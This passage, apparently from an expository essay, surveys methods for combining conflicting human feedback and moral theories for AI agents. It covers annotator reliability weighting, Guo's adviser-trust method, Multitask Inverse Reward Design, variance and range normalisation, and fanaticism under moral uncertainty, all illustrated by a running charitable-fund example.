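*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies a more general version of this idea to people who compare pairs of answers from language models. Each annotator has a table of nine probabilities, one for each combination of the label they give (first answer better, tie, second answer better) and the true label. The program uses its current tables to infer the likely true labels, uses those to re-estimate the tables, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. Each round improves the fit, but the process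 may not reach the best possible fit.

The program then learns more from comparisons on which reliable annotators agree, whereas ordinary training would treat a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. When the annotators are equally reliable, Huang and colleagues' measure of consensus is 1 for the 5–0 vote and 0.03 for the 3–2 vote. They then rescale this measure so that even an evenly split comparison keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

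Their method assumes that every comparison has a true answer, though they describe this as a statistical device, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct. The assumption suits employees recalling a founder's wishes, but it could be very unfair to donors. If a donor consistently opposes the majority, the program will estimate that her labels are usually wrong and treat her vote as evidence against whatever she votes for. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes choosing the target as the central statistical problem, where the target could be an average utility, the utility of a subgroup or an individual, or a compromise that holds up under different assumptions.

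Advisers can also agree when they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some of annotators' answers reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that the task helps to create, and some reflect no preference at all. If neither Ben nor Chloe has thought about wetlands, the wording of a question may push both towards the same answer. Their agreement would then show only that the wording was suggestive.

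### Guo's method

Some methods learn whom to trust while the agent is already making decisions. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) extends an earlier technique from one trainer of known consistency to several trainers, whose consistency it estimates as their feedback arrives. *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) also estimates trust as it goes, without known right answers. *Multi-Advisor Dynamic Decision Making* (Guo, 2023) explains that maximum-likelihood methods can badly misjudge advisers when data are scarce, and that these early errors mislead later decisions.

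Guo's method counts how many of each adviser's answers have been judged right (*r*) and wrong (*w*). The agent's trust in an adviser is (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *w* + 2), which starts at 0.5, and its uncertainty about that trust is 2/(*r* + *w* + 2), which starts at 1. For each yes-or-no question, the agent calculates the probability that "yes" is correct in two ways. The first is a weighted vote, which divides its trust in the advisers who said yes by its total trust in all the advisers. The second is Bayes' rule, using the agent's trust in each adviser as the probability that she is right. The agent relies on the vote while its uncertainty is high and shifts towards Bayes' rule as the counts grow.

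The agent then treats the more probable answer as the truth. It adds an amount to *r* for everyone who gave that answer and to *w* for everyone who did not. The amount is the difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so trust changes only a little when the two are close.

Suppose Ana and Ben say yes to the first question and Chloe says no. The vote gives "yes" a probability of 2/3, so the credit is 1/3. Trust in Ana and Ben rises to 0.57 and trust in Chloe falls to 0.43. If they split the same way on the second question, the figures become 0.64 and 0.36. Nobody has shown that Chloe was wrong, but the Bayesian part of the method already counts her "no" as a slight reason for "yes". Elga warned against this kind of circularity in his argument about the two friends judging horse races. Guo and colleagues avoid it only by assuming that more than half of the advisers do better than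 chance.

The method works well when the assumption holds. Guo and colleagues simulated 50 advisers and 1,000 questions, with each adviser answering about a tenth of them. The combined rule was more accurate than a simple majority, a weighted vote or Bayes' rule alone in almost every setting. Voting did slightly better only when all the advisers were equally accurate, so that there were no differences in reliability to learn, and were right less than 75% of the time.

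*MADDM* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2023) extended the method to advisers who charge for their answers. The circularity did harm when the advisers' average accuracy was low, because bad advisers misled the agent early and then kept its trust. A majority vote among three randomly chosen advisers did better than the method in that case. Asking every adviser about the first few decisions helped, because later estimates of trust were then based on more reliable verdicts. This raised the average payoff from 5.19 to 7.09 in the setting with lower stakes. The simulated advisers erred independently, so none of these experiments tested what happens when advisers share a source.

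### What a few certain answers are worth

Even one answer that the agent knows for certain can help it decide which adviser to trust. Singleton and Booth, in *Who's the Expert?*, describe two doctors who disagree about whether a patient has a certain condition. Their disagreement shows that they cannot both be experts on the condition, but not which of them to doubt. However, Dr A had also said that an earlier patient did not have the condition, and a reliable blood test showed that he did. This gives the agent a reason to believe Dr B about the current patient, even though the test was on somebody else. The inference assumes that both doctors are honest and that a doctor's expertise is the same for every patient.

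The fund might also find a letter in which the founder chose between two earlier projects. Suppose the probability that the founder would make that choice is 0.8 if Ana's scores are right, 0.7 if Ben's are and 0.5 if Chloe's are. An agent that had trusted all three equally should now divide its credence in the ratio 8 : 7 : 5, which gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. These are the credences in the running example, so one letter would be enough to justify them. They are also easily changed, since a second letter with the same probabilities would move them to 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. If Ana, Ben and Chloe stand for moral theories, no such letter exists, and the agent has to base its credences on the arguments for and against each theory.

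### When confident sources contradict each other

Bayes' rule works well when advisers make random mistakes, but it can fail badly when two sources are almost certain of different things. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A program that learns from her words assigns a high probability to her preferring toast, while one that learns from her behaviour does the same for cake. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. Either way, at least one program has a misspecified model, meaning a false model of how Alice's words or actions relate to her values.

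To see how multiplication fails, suppose Alice might also like pasta best. The program that studies her words reports "toast". Its model gives this report a probability of 0.99 if she prefers toast, 0.01 if she prefers pasta and 0.00001 if she prefers cake. The program that studies her actions reports "cake", with the probabilities for toast and cake swapped. Multiplying gives 0.0000099 for toast, the same for cake, and 0.0001 for pasta. An agent that began with equal credences would now be 83% sure that Alice prefers pasta, which neither program reported.

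These products are all very small, which means that the evidence is very improbable on every hypothesis. When that happens, one of the models is probably false. The agent could allow for this from the start by assuming that each program has a 10% chance of being broken and naming one of the three foods at random. Its credence in pasta then falls to 3%, and toast and cake get 49% each.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues agree that more realistic models help, but they think a perfect model of human error is very hard to get. They want a method that leaves the agent uncertain when two learned reward functions conflict, even if the agent cannot identify what went wrong. They did not test their method against the simple allowance for broken sources, which would have been a useful comparison.

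### What the combined belief should contain

In this setting, a state has features that the agent can count, such as cakes baked or hours spent, and a reward function is a list of weights, one for each feature. The agent has two such lists and needs a probability distribution over the true list. It will use the distribution to act, to learn more about the true reward, and to avoid closing off options in the meantime. It must act before it has learned everything, because a household robot would be useless if it couldn't bake a cake until it had found out how its owner wanted the walls painted.

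Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose four conditions, or desiderata, that a good distribution should meet.

The distribution should include every list that takes each weight from one source or the other. If mistakes affect features independently, the first source may be right about cakes and the second about toast, so the correct list may differ from both of theirs.

**Intermediate trade-offs.** The distribution should also include exchange rates between those of the two sources. Suppose an assistant can book Alice a flight that costs $1 and takes 9 hours, $2 and 5 hours, $6 and 2 hours, or $9 and 1 hour. She says that she wants the shortest flight, which the assistant records as a weight of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings suggest −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The first pair of weights favors the $9 flight, and the second favors the $1 flight. But if an hour is worth between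 $0.25 and $1.33 to her, the $2 flight is best, and if it is worth between $1.33 and $3, the $6 flight is best. The assistant should keep all four flights as options until it has asked her.

**Respect for agreement** requires that if both inputs lead to the same behaviour, the distribution should lead to it too. A robot whose two sources both favour using soap should wash the dishes with soap without asking. In the strong version, the agent follows the inputs on each feature where they agree. The medium version applies only when the inputs lead to the same behaviour in every respect, and the weak version only when all the mixed lists also lead to that behaviour. Even the weak version has a drawback, because the two sources may agree on something bad.

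**Balance.** The behaviour each input recommends should appear about equally often in the distribution. Otherwise a source that happens to use large numbers, as Chloe does, would outweigh the other.

These conditions are in tension, because the more the agent relies on what its sources agree about, the less protection it has when both are wrong.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, combines the behaviour that the two reward functions would produce and leaves their weights alone. To draw one reward function from the distribution, the agent goes through four steps:

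1. It draws a random number *b* between 0 and 1, from a distribution that treats the two inputs alike.
2. It simulates a batch of runs through its environment. Each run has probability *b* of coming from an agent that pursues the first input reward, and otherwise comes from an agent that pursues the second.
3. It treats the whole batch as the work of one person and infers what that person wanted. For this it uses maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard technique that finds a reward function whose pursuit yields the same average features as the observed behaviour.
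4. It keeps the result as one sample and starts again with a new *b*.

If *b* is 0.3, a batch of ten runs might contain three that make cake and seven that make toast. An agent pursuing the inferred reward would then make cake and toast in about those proportions.

The matching in step 3 leads to the method's main theorem. Let *F*₁ and *F*₂ be the average features that result from pursuing each input reward. Any reward function in the distribution then yields average features

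*F* = *α**F*₁ + (1 − *α*)*F*₂, with *α* between 0 and 1.

So if both inputs would use the same amount of soap, every sampled reward function uses that amount too, which is the strong version of respect for agreement. The true reward is a weighted sum of features, so the true value of following any sample lies between the true values of following the two inputs. The agent therefore does at least as well as it would have by following the worse input. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this the best possible bound for following rewards drawn from a combined distribution, but it offers little protection if both inputs are bad.

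The method leaves out the mixed lists, because every simulated run comes from an agent that pursues one of the two inputs. A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", adds them by drawing runs from agents that pursue any of the mixed lists. If the inputs differ on ten features, there are 1,024 such lists.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare both versions with five simpler methods. The additive method adds the two input reward functions, with a chosen weight on one of them, to produce a single reward function. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) had combined rewards this way in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tuning the weight by hand. The Gaussian method treats each input as the true reward function plus random noise, which gives a bell curve centred on the midpoint between the two inputs.

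| Method | Version of respect for agreement met | Mixed lists | Intermediate trade-offs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | medium | no | no | no |
| Gaussian | none | yes | yes | no |
| Weighted averages of the two inputs | medium | no | no | roughly |
| Weighted averages of all mixed lists | weak | yes | yes | roughly |
| Equal probability on each mixed list | weak | yes | no | yes |
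| Multitask Inverse Reward Design | strong | no | no | yes |
| MIRD-IF | weak | yes | yes | yes |

### Keeping options open

An agent that expects to learn more about values should avoid destroying its ability to act on what it learns. This ability is its option value. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measure the threat to it with a modified version of attainable utility preservation, a method due to Turner and colleagues. Let *Q*ᵣ(*s*, *a*) be the total reward, according to reward function *r*, that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then does as well as possible by *r*. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The impact of an action is its average loss over the candidate reward functions:

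Impact(*s*, *a*) = E*ᵣ*[max(*Q*ᵣ(*s*, ∅) − *Q*ᵣ(*s*, *a*), 0)].

A gain for one candidate does not cancel a loss for another. The agent takes the action with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* Impact(*s*, *a*), where *λ* sets how much weight it gives to its options.

Suppose the fund could drain a marsh to make a building site. If two reward functions are equally likely, and draining would lose 8 units of value according to one and none according to the other, its impact is 4. With *λ* = 1, the agent drains the marsh only if this is worth at least 4 more than leaving it alone. Turner and colleagues' original method subtracts the penalty from the reward itself, which discourages any plan that would eventually have a large impact. The modified agent can begin such a plan and stop at the step that would destroy an option. For example, the fund could buy land suitable for either a clinic or a school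 and wait for more advice before laying the foundations.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen, where the agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but cannot reverse a step. They ran each method five times in each situation.

In one test, the first input gave cake a weight of 3, the second gave toast a weight of 3, and both gave pasta a weight of 1. If mistakes affect features independently, the true weights could be 0 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta, so the agent should save the flour. The four methods that cover the mixed lists did this. Multitask Inverse Reward Design made dough, because every run it simulated had ended in cake or toast. But neither input would lead an agent to make pasta, so by the strong version of respect for agreement, making dough was right and saving the flour was overcautious. Whether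 making dough was right therefore depends on what kind of mistake the agent expects from its sources, which the experiment cannot determine.

In another test, the two sources agreed. One, written by hand, rewarded cake. The other came from the method of Shah and colleagues, which infers people's preferences from how they have left their surroundings. In their example, a robot that finds an unbroken vase in a room where people have been walking can infer that they took care not to break it. In this test, the kitchen already contained a cake, so the method inferred a small positive weight for cakes. Every approach made another cake except the Gaussian one, whose bell curve left about a 22% chance that Alice disliked cake.

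Shah and colleagues' method also shows how easily a source can go wrong. In one of their tests, a person had used up a battery to keep a toy train running, and the method inferred that she wanted the train to run but also that she disliked having batteries. In another test, the person had never had to avoid a vase that stood far from her path, so the method ignored the vase and the robot walked through it.

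In the last kitchen test, one source gave toast a weight of 1, and the other gave cake a weight that varied between 0.01 and 0.7. The agent should make dough, which serves both, and then stop. The additive method always went on to make toast. The two versions of Multitask Inverse Reward Design favoured the larger weight least often, because they compare behaviour rather than weights, but they sometimes did nothing. After a batch in which every run made toast, the inference step could put a negative weight on dough, so the agent avoided making it.

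The method has not been shown to work outside small problems. It needs a full model of the environment and a list of every state, and it must solve an inverse reinforcement learning problem for each sample. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also did not test how well the distributions guide an agent's questions, even though guiding questions is the main use of the condition on intermediate trade-offs.

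In more recent work, Baur and colleagues still multiply probabilities, which come from a separate explicit model of each kind of feedback. They approximate the posterior with neural networks, which makes the calculation feasible in larger problems. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is nearly optimal, their system scored 100 and 95 on two navigation tasks, while averaging separately learned reward functions scored 55 and 47.

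They also gave the system feedback that did not fit its models. With faulty comparisons, ratings or stop signals, it kept at least 90% of its normal performance on two tasks, whereas systems that relied on the faulty kind alone kept between 22% and 79%. Faulty demonstrations cut its performance to 38% and 50% of normal. The system had assumed that the demonstrators were more reliable than they were, the error Ghosal and colleagues warn about. Each action in a demonstration contributes one factor, so overconfidence can build up with each action.

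These results do not show that multiplication would work for Alice. The faults changed how noisy or how strict the simulated people were, but not what they appeared to want. If an agent learned from what Alice says and what she eats, the two sources would consistently point to different values, and more data from each would only make the agent more confident in both.

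## Putting the advisers' scores on one scale

Once the agent has set its credences in Ana, Ben and Chloe, it can choose the project with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum of the project's scores, each weighted by the agent's credence in the adviser who gave it. If the agent uses the scores as the advisers wrote them, it chooses the wetland.

This result depends on the units the advisers use. Adding a constant to all of Chloe's scores doesn't change the ranking, because it raises every total by the same amount. But multiplying her scores by ten has the same effect as multiplying her credence by ten. If she marks out of 100 while the others mark out of 10, she gets 2.5/(0.40 + 0.35 + 2.5), or 77%, of the total weight. Ecoffet and Lehman, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), warn of the same problem in learning programs, where a theory measured in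 "micro-utils" will overwhelm one measured in "utils".

### The case for averaging

Averaging is attractive because it lets the agent hedge. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) describes Susan, a doctor with one vial of a drug and three patients: a man and two chimpanzees. She thinks chimpanzees' welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's.

| | Chimpanzees don't count | Chimpanzees count fully | Average |
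|---|---|---|---|
| All to the man | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Split the drug | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| All to the chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100 |

On each view, splitting the drug is only slightly worse than the best choice, while either of the other choices risks a serious wrong.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should handle moral uncertainty the same way as uncertainty about facts. They imagine Sophie, who thinks it would be wrong to eat a chicken if chickens are persons. She is unsure whether they are, and she can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. If different rules applied to the two kinds of doubt, she might have a strong reason to pay somebody to find out which kind she had before she decided what to eat, which seems absurd.

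It makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, but somebody who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is 7.

This argument supports treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but it doesn't show that averaging is right for either. MacAskill and colleagues accept that if people should be averse to risk about facts, they should be equally averse to risk about values. The argument also assumes that the scores share a unit. Susan's scores do, because curing the man is worth 100 on both views, but nothing in the fund's table gives its advisers' scores a common unit.

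### Giving each adviser an equal say

Range normalisation rescales each adviser's scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories, and economists call it the zero-one rule. Variance normalisation subtracts each adviser's average score and divides by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Ana's scores of 10, 8 and 0 have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 4.32, so they become 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39.

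| Totals for the fund | Clinic | School | Wetland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as written | 4 | 15.3 | 28.5 |
| Equal range | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Equal variance | −0.37 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Equal range, without the clinic | | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Equal variance, without the clinic | | −0.20 | 0.20 |

Both methods choose the school when all three projects are available. Andrew Sepielli objected that Lockhart's choice of the range was arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the distance from the average option to the best. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that the best method is the one that gives every theory an equal say, which they argue is variance normalisation.

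Range normalisation uses only each adviser's best and worst scores and ignores how the options between them are scored. Suppose one adviser rates five of ten projects good and five bad, while another rates one superb, one terrible and the other eight middling. Range normalisation gives both advisers the same distance from best to worst. In most choices between two projects, the first adviser then has a preference as large as the whole range, while the second hardly ever does. Variance normalisation corrects for this by making the second adviser's best-to-worst distance 2.2 times the first's. In an extreme case from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from 10 billion people in agony to 10 billion lives saved, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If the two theories' ranges are equal, a lie is as bad on the second theory as 10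 billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer even to save her family.

A geometrical argument supports variance more generally. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on the choice, so we might measure a theory's influence by its distance from complete indifference. Ana's scores correspond to the point (10, 8, 0). The nearest point with equal scores is (6, 6, 6), which is √(4² + 2² + 6²), or about 7.5, away. For any given number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories at equal distances from indifference have equal variances.

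The second argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose you know nothing about how an agent will divide its credence among theories. Adding a tiny amount of credence to one theory should then improve the agent's decision, by that theory's own standard, by the same amount whichever theory you choose. Given some further assumptions, only variance normalisation achieves this.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show that other reasonable assumptions about distance lead to range normalisation or to equalising the average distance from the median. Other assumptions about voting power lead to equalising the average difference between pairs of options. They prefer variance normalisation because it is the only method that follows from both the distance argument and the voting-power argument, but they call this conclusion tentative.

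It is also unclear why a theory should have an equal say. Sepielli points out that a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly, and that if a theory implies that little is at stake, the agent should represent it that way. MacAskill and colleagues agree when there is a fact about how the stakes compare, and use equal say only when there isn't. The principle is much more natural for donors, because each has a claim to a share of the decision. If the advisers are employees recalling the founder's values, equal say is only a guess about how each of them assigns scores, and the agent would do better to ask them all to use the same marking scheme.

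### Removing an option

Suppose the owner of the clinic's site refuses to sell. The agent was going to build the school anyway, but under both methods it now chooses the wetland. With two options left, each adviser's favourite gets the top score and the other option gets the bottom one, however small the difference was before. On the zero-to-one scale, Ben's preference for the wetland over the school grows from 0.4 to 1 and Chloe's from 0.6 to 1, while Ana's opposite preference grows only from 0.8 to 1. The decision becomes a vote weighted by credence, which the wetland wins by 0.60 to 0.40.

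Such votes can produce a cycle of preferences. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jason, who is hiring one of three applicants. He has 30% credence in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. When only two applicants are available, the vote favours A over B, B over C, and C over A.

The agent can avoid this problem by setting the scale over a wider set of options than the current ones. If it keeps the scale it used for all three projects, the school still leads by 0.63 to 0.60 after the clinic is removed. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour this "broad" approach, which averages the variance over all the sets of options the agent might face, weighted by how likely each set was. It also lets an adviser treat some decisions as trivial, whereas under the "narrow" approach, which uses only the current options, Ana's faint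 preference about the fund's letterhead would count as much as her views on the clinic.

In their book, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow approach, although two of the three also wrote the article. Their main practical reason is that nobody can survey every possible option. They add that a person whose preferences go round in circles is not necessarily open to exploitation. They also argue that moral theories, unlike voters, cannot misreport their rankings to take advantage of the method. This last defence is weaker for human advisers such as Ana, Ben and Chloe, who can misreport theirs.

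The difficulty of surveying options matters because even an absurd option can affect the result. Suppose the fund also considers a landfill site that Ana scores at −10 and that Ben and Chloe score at 0, level with the clinic. Nobody wants the landfill, but including it doubles Ana's range and so halves her influence. The range-normalised totals become 0.40 for the clinic, 0.67 for the school and 0.80 for the wetland. A fund could limit this problem by setting its scale from the applications it has received over the past ten years.

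Scaling by variance also makes the result depend on how the agent counts the options. Suppose the reserve could have a red, a blue or a green gate, and the agent counts these as three options. All the advisers are indifferent between the gates, but the repeated scores change the standard deviations, and the wetland overtakes the school, by 0.003. To fix this, MacAskill and colleagues give each option a size, so that the three versions of the reserve share the weight the reserve had as a single option. This works if the agent can tell which options are the same, but somebody still has to choose the sizes.

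Duplicate options don't affect range normalisation. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online essay from the same collaboration, compares five methods and finds that range normalisation, "simplistic though it is", has the best formal properties. When the agent normalises over plans for what to do after each possible observation, variance can depend on whether it will notice the colour of a distant star. But the essay considers the distance from an average plan to the best one more meaningful than the range, because a scale that depends on the worst possible outcome may invite extortion. It also notes that removing irrelevant options can affect any method of this kind, unless the method ignores unanimous preferences or lets one theory dictate.

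### Whether theories share a real unit

Giving the advisers equal say would be a mistake if Chloe is right that more is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which only humans have value on one theory, while on another each animal also has half the value of a human. A world with 100 humans is worth 100 on both theories. Adding 800 animals leaves its value at 100 on the first theory and raises it to 500 on the second. If no available world is better than this one and an empty world is the worst, range normalisation scales the second theory's 500 down to 100, so the 100 humans are worth only 20. Somebody who came to care about animals would have to conclude that humans matter only a fifth as much as they had thought.

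Two theories can agree about every choice and every gamble but differ in how much is at stake. Suppose Sophie used to value her family above strangers and now decides that everybody counts equally. She may think that her family matters less than she believed, or that strangers matter more. MacAskill and colleagues call the second view an amplified version of the first. A method that uses only the pattern of scores cannot tell the two apart.

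It is harder to say what makes such comparisons true. Jacob Ross and Sepielli suggested finding a part of the two theories that agrees and using it to set the exchange rate. For example, utilitarianism adds up years of life, while one version of prioritarianism adds up the square roots of people's years, so that extra years matter more for those who have had fewer. On both theories, saving two 16-year-olds for nine more years is twice as good as saving one. Each rescue is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, a rate of 9 to 1. If the people are 64, the theories still agree that saving two is twice as good as saving one, but each rescue is now worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian, and the rate is about 16.5 to 1. The parts that agree therefore don't set a single rate.

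MacAskill and colleagues instead compare choiceworthiness to mass. It seems possible for everything in the universe to have twice its actual mass, with all the ratios unchanged. If choiceworthiness is also a real quantity, an option can have more of it on one theory than on another. Those amounts would make a comparison between theories true or false, but the agent would still need a way to discover which comparisons are true. For that, they recommend ordinary moral argument and dividing one's credence between versions of a theory with different stakes.

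They apply this to Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries must give much of their money to the poor. Giving about $3,200 to the right charity saves a life. They think it would be wrong to refuse to spend that much to save a drowning child from a one-in-ten chance of death. That would make the stakes at least ten times as high if Singer is right as if he is wrong, so a 10% credence in his view would be enough to make giving the better choice. They are much less sure that refusing would be wrong if the child's chance of death were one in a hundred. Their exchange rate is therefore uncertain by a factor of about ten, which is roughly the size of the agent's problem with Chloe.

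Dividing credence between versions doesn't settle that problem. Suppose Chloe means her marks out of 100 literally with probability *q*, and otherwise should have marked out of 10. If the agent keeps Ana's and Ben's units fixed and averages over Chloe's, the wetland wins if *q* is above 2.2%. But the agent could instead keep Chloe's units fixed and suppose that Ana's and Ben's scores may be ten times too small. Then the wetland wins only if *q* is above 18.5%. Both calculations represent the same doubt, so the agent needs some further reason to choose between them.

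A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests a more practical unit, the value of one more dollar. The fund could ask each adviser how many points another £10,000 in its reserves would be worth. If Ana and Ben say 1 and Chloe says 10, the agent should divide Chloe's scores by ten. If all three say 1, Chloe does think the choice of project matters more. However, this method would give enormous weight to an adviser who saw almost no use for money. It can also underfund an adviser's projects if they have diminishing returns. The less money the projects get, the more she values each extra pound, so the method reduces her weight and gives them even less. The commenter noticed this second problem and concluded that the unit might work for learning somebody's values but not for moral uncertainty.

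### Theories that share no unit

Some philosophers think moral theories almost never share a unit. Brian Hedden's example compares total utilitarianism, which adds up everybody's happiness, with average utilitarianism. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If one unit of happiness counts the same in the total as in the average, the agent should adopt the policy unless it is more than 99.99999999% sure that the average is what matters. Hedden finds this crazy, and argues that other exchange rates lead to the same problem at different population sizes.

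This is good evidence that some pairs of theories have no natural exchange rate, but it doesn't show that every pair lacks one. Susan's two views about chimpanzees, for example, differ on a single point and are easy to compare. A reasonable agent should therefore use a shared unit where it has grounds for one, and give theories an equal say where it doesn't.

To combine the two kinds of theory, Ecoffet and Lehman follow MacAskill's earlier suggestion of first merging all the theories that share a unit into one "virtual" theory and then weighing it against the others. MacAskill and colleagues have since found that this method can make an option win because the agent has stopped believing a theory that favoured it. Suppose the agent has credence 4/9 in a theory that ranks three options in the order A, B, C and shares no unit with the rest. It has credence 2/9 in a second theory that scores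 them 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in a third that scores them 0, 10 and 20 on the same scale. Merging the second and third gives a theory with credence 5/9 that ranks the options C, B, A, so the agent chooses C. If the agent then gives up the second theory, the first has 4/7 of the credence and the agent chooses A. MacAskill and colleagues now tentatively suggest setting one scale for the whole group of theories that share a unit and then averaging over every theory in a single step, which selects A in both cases.

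### Fanaticism

An agent that accepts a shared unit risks fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny credence determines every choice because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Equal say limits this risk, since a theory with 1% of the credence then has only about 1% of the influence.

The worst cases involve infinite scores. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which the lie is worth 9.99, and has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The average score for lying is minus infinity, and would be even if his credence in that theory were one in a billion. But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting people die is infinitely wrong. Both options then average minus infinity, so he can't use the averages to choose between them.

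Large finite scores are enough to let a theory with little credence decide the outcome. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person. The left room has four residents, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot has 0.99 credence in a utilitarian theory, which scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. It has 0.01 credence in a theory that imposes a near-absolute duty to the person it can see, which scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. Weighted by credence, the average scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters the right room even though the theory it is 99% sure of scores the left room higher.

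Szabo and colleagues call a rule *k*-fanatical if, whatever theories and options the agent starts with, adding some set of new theories with a total credence of at most *k* would change the ranking of the options to the one the new theories would give alone. They prove the following results for credences below one half.

| Rule | How it chooses | Credence that can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | highest average score | any, however small |
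| Maximin | highest worst score | any, however small |
| *k*-trimmed mean | highest average after dropping extreme scores, up to credence *k* at each end | any above *k* |
| Highest median | highest middle score, weighted by credence | none |

Trimming 10% from each end removes the robot's low-credence theory, and it goes left. So does a robot that uses the median.

However, these rules can ignore stakes that ought to count. If one theory has more than half the credence, the median follows it even when a rival with 49% predicts a catastrophe. In the fund's case, the median chooses the wetland whether Chloe marks out of 10 or 100, because Ben and Chloe together have most of the credence. It would choose the wetland however terrible Ana thought it was. Trimming 10% changes nothing for the fund, since no adviser's credence is that low. Trimming 30% drops Chloe's high scores for the school and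 the wetland, and the school wins. But if Chloe was right about the stakes, the agent has discarded its most important report. Szabo and colleagues recommend a moderate amount of trimming and leave open how much.

Ross considered two other replies. One is to accept the result, however strange. The other is to give fanatical theories zero or infinitely small credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both. Accepting the result doesn't help Doug when his options have no defined ranking, and having no credence in a theory means being certain that no argument could ever support it. They suggest that Doug's two theories might agree about how bad a lie is but not about how good saving a life is. Saving a life would then be infinitely less important on the absolutist theory than on the utilitarian one. If Doug gives this comparison even a little credence, he should lie.

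Another reply is to cap the scores. If no score can go below −100, the robot's second theory gives −100 to both rooms, the averages become −1.99 and −2.98, and the robot goes left. But the capped scores no longer show which room is worse according to that theory. Gentler limits keep the order and shrink the differences between scores. MacAskill and colleagues object that these limits too lead to bizarre advice near the limit and make present decisions depend on how much good or harm has already happened.

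Their main reply is that fanaticism is a problem for decision theory in general. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. That small probability would have dominated any calculation about whether to go ahead. The physicists did more calculations, and nobody would have concluded that the end of the world must be less bad than it seemed. This is a good reason not to shrink a theory's stakes just because they are inconvenient, but the agent still has no rule for the infinite cases.

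For finite stakes, it also suggests checking the numbers before changing the rule. The robot's second theory prevails only if the difference in value it assigns between the rooms is more than 99 times the difference the utilitarian theory assigns. Szabo and colleagues made it 9,000 times as large, basing their figures on similar examples in the literature. A designer who couldn't defend a ratio above 99 would not need to change the rule to prevent fanaticism.

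## Choosing a rule for combining the judgements

An agent can check the exchange rate between its advisers' scores only if those scores share a unit. If they don't, it can impose a scale, as normalised scoring does, or use a rule that never compares one adviser's scores with another's. There are many such rules, and they lead to different decisions about the fund.

### Following the most trusted adviser

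The simplest rule is to do whatever the most trusted adviser recommends. Philosophers call this rule My Favourite Theory, and under it the fund would build Ana's clinic. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, observes that many people already live this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to act accordingly.

The usual objection is that the rule ignores stakes. Like the median, it can select an act that is catastrophic according to a theory the agent trusts only slightly less. Gustafsson, who defended the rule with Olle Torpman in 2014, replies that if two theories share no unit, nobody can say which has more at stake. This is a fair reply for such theories, but it gives no reason to use the rule for theories that do share a unit, such as Susan's two views about chimpanzees.

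The rule's result also depends on how the agent counts theories. Suppose Ana's 0.40 is divided equally between two versions of her view, which both favour the clinic but differ about how to staff it. If the agent counts them separately, each has 0.20, Ben becomes the favourite with 0.35, and the fund builds the wetland. Gustafsson and Torpman propose counting two theories as one if the agent is certain that they will never recommend different actions.

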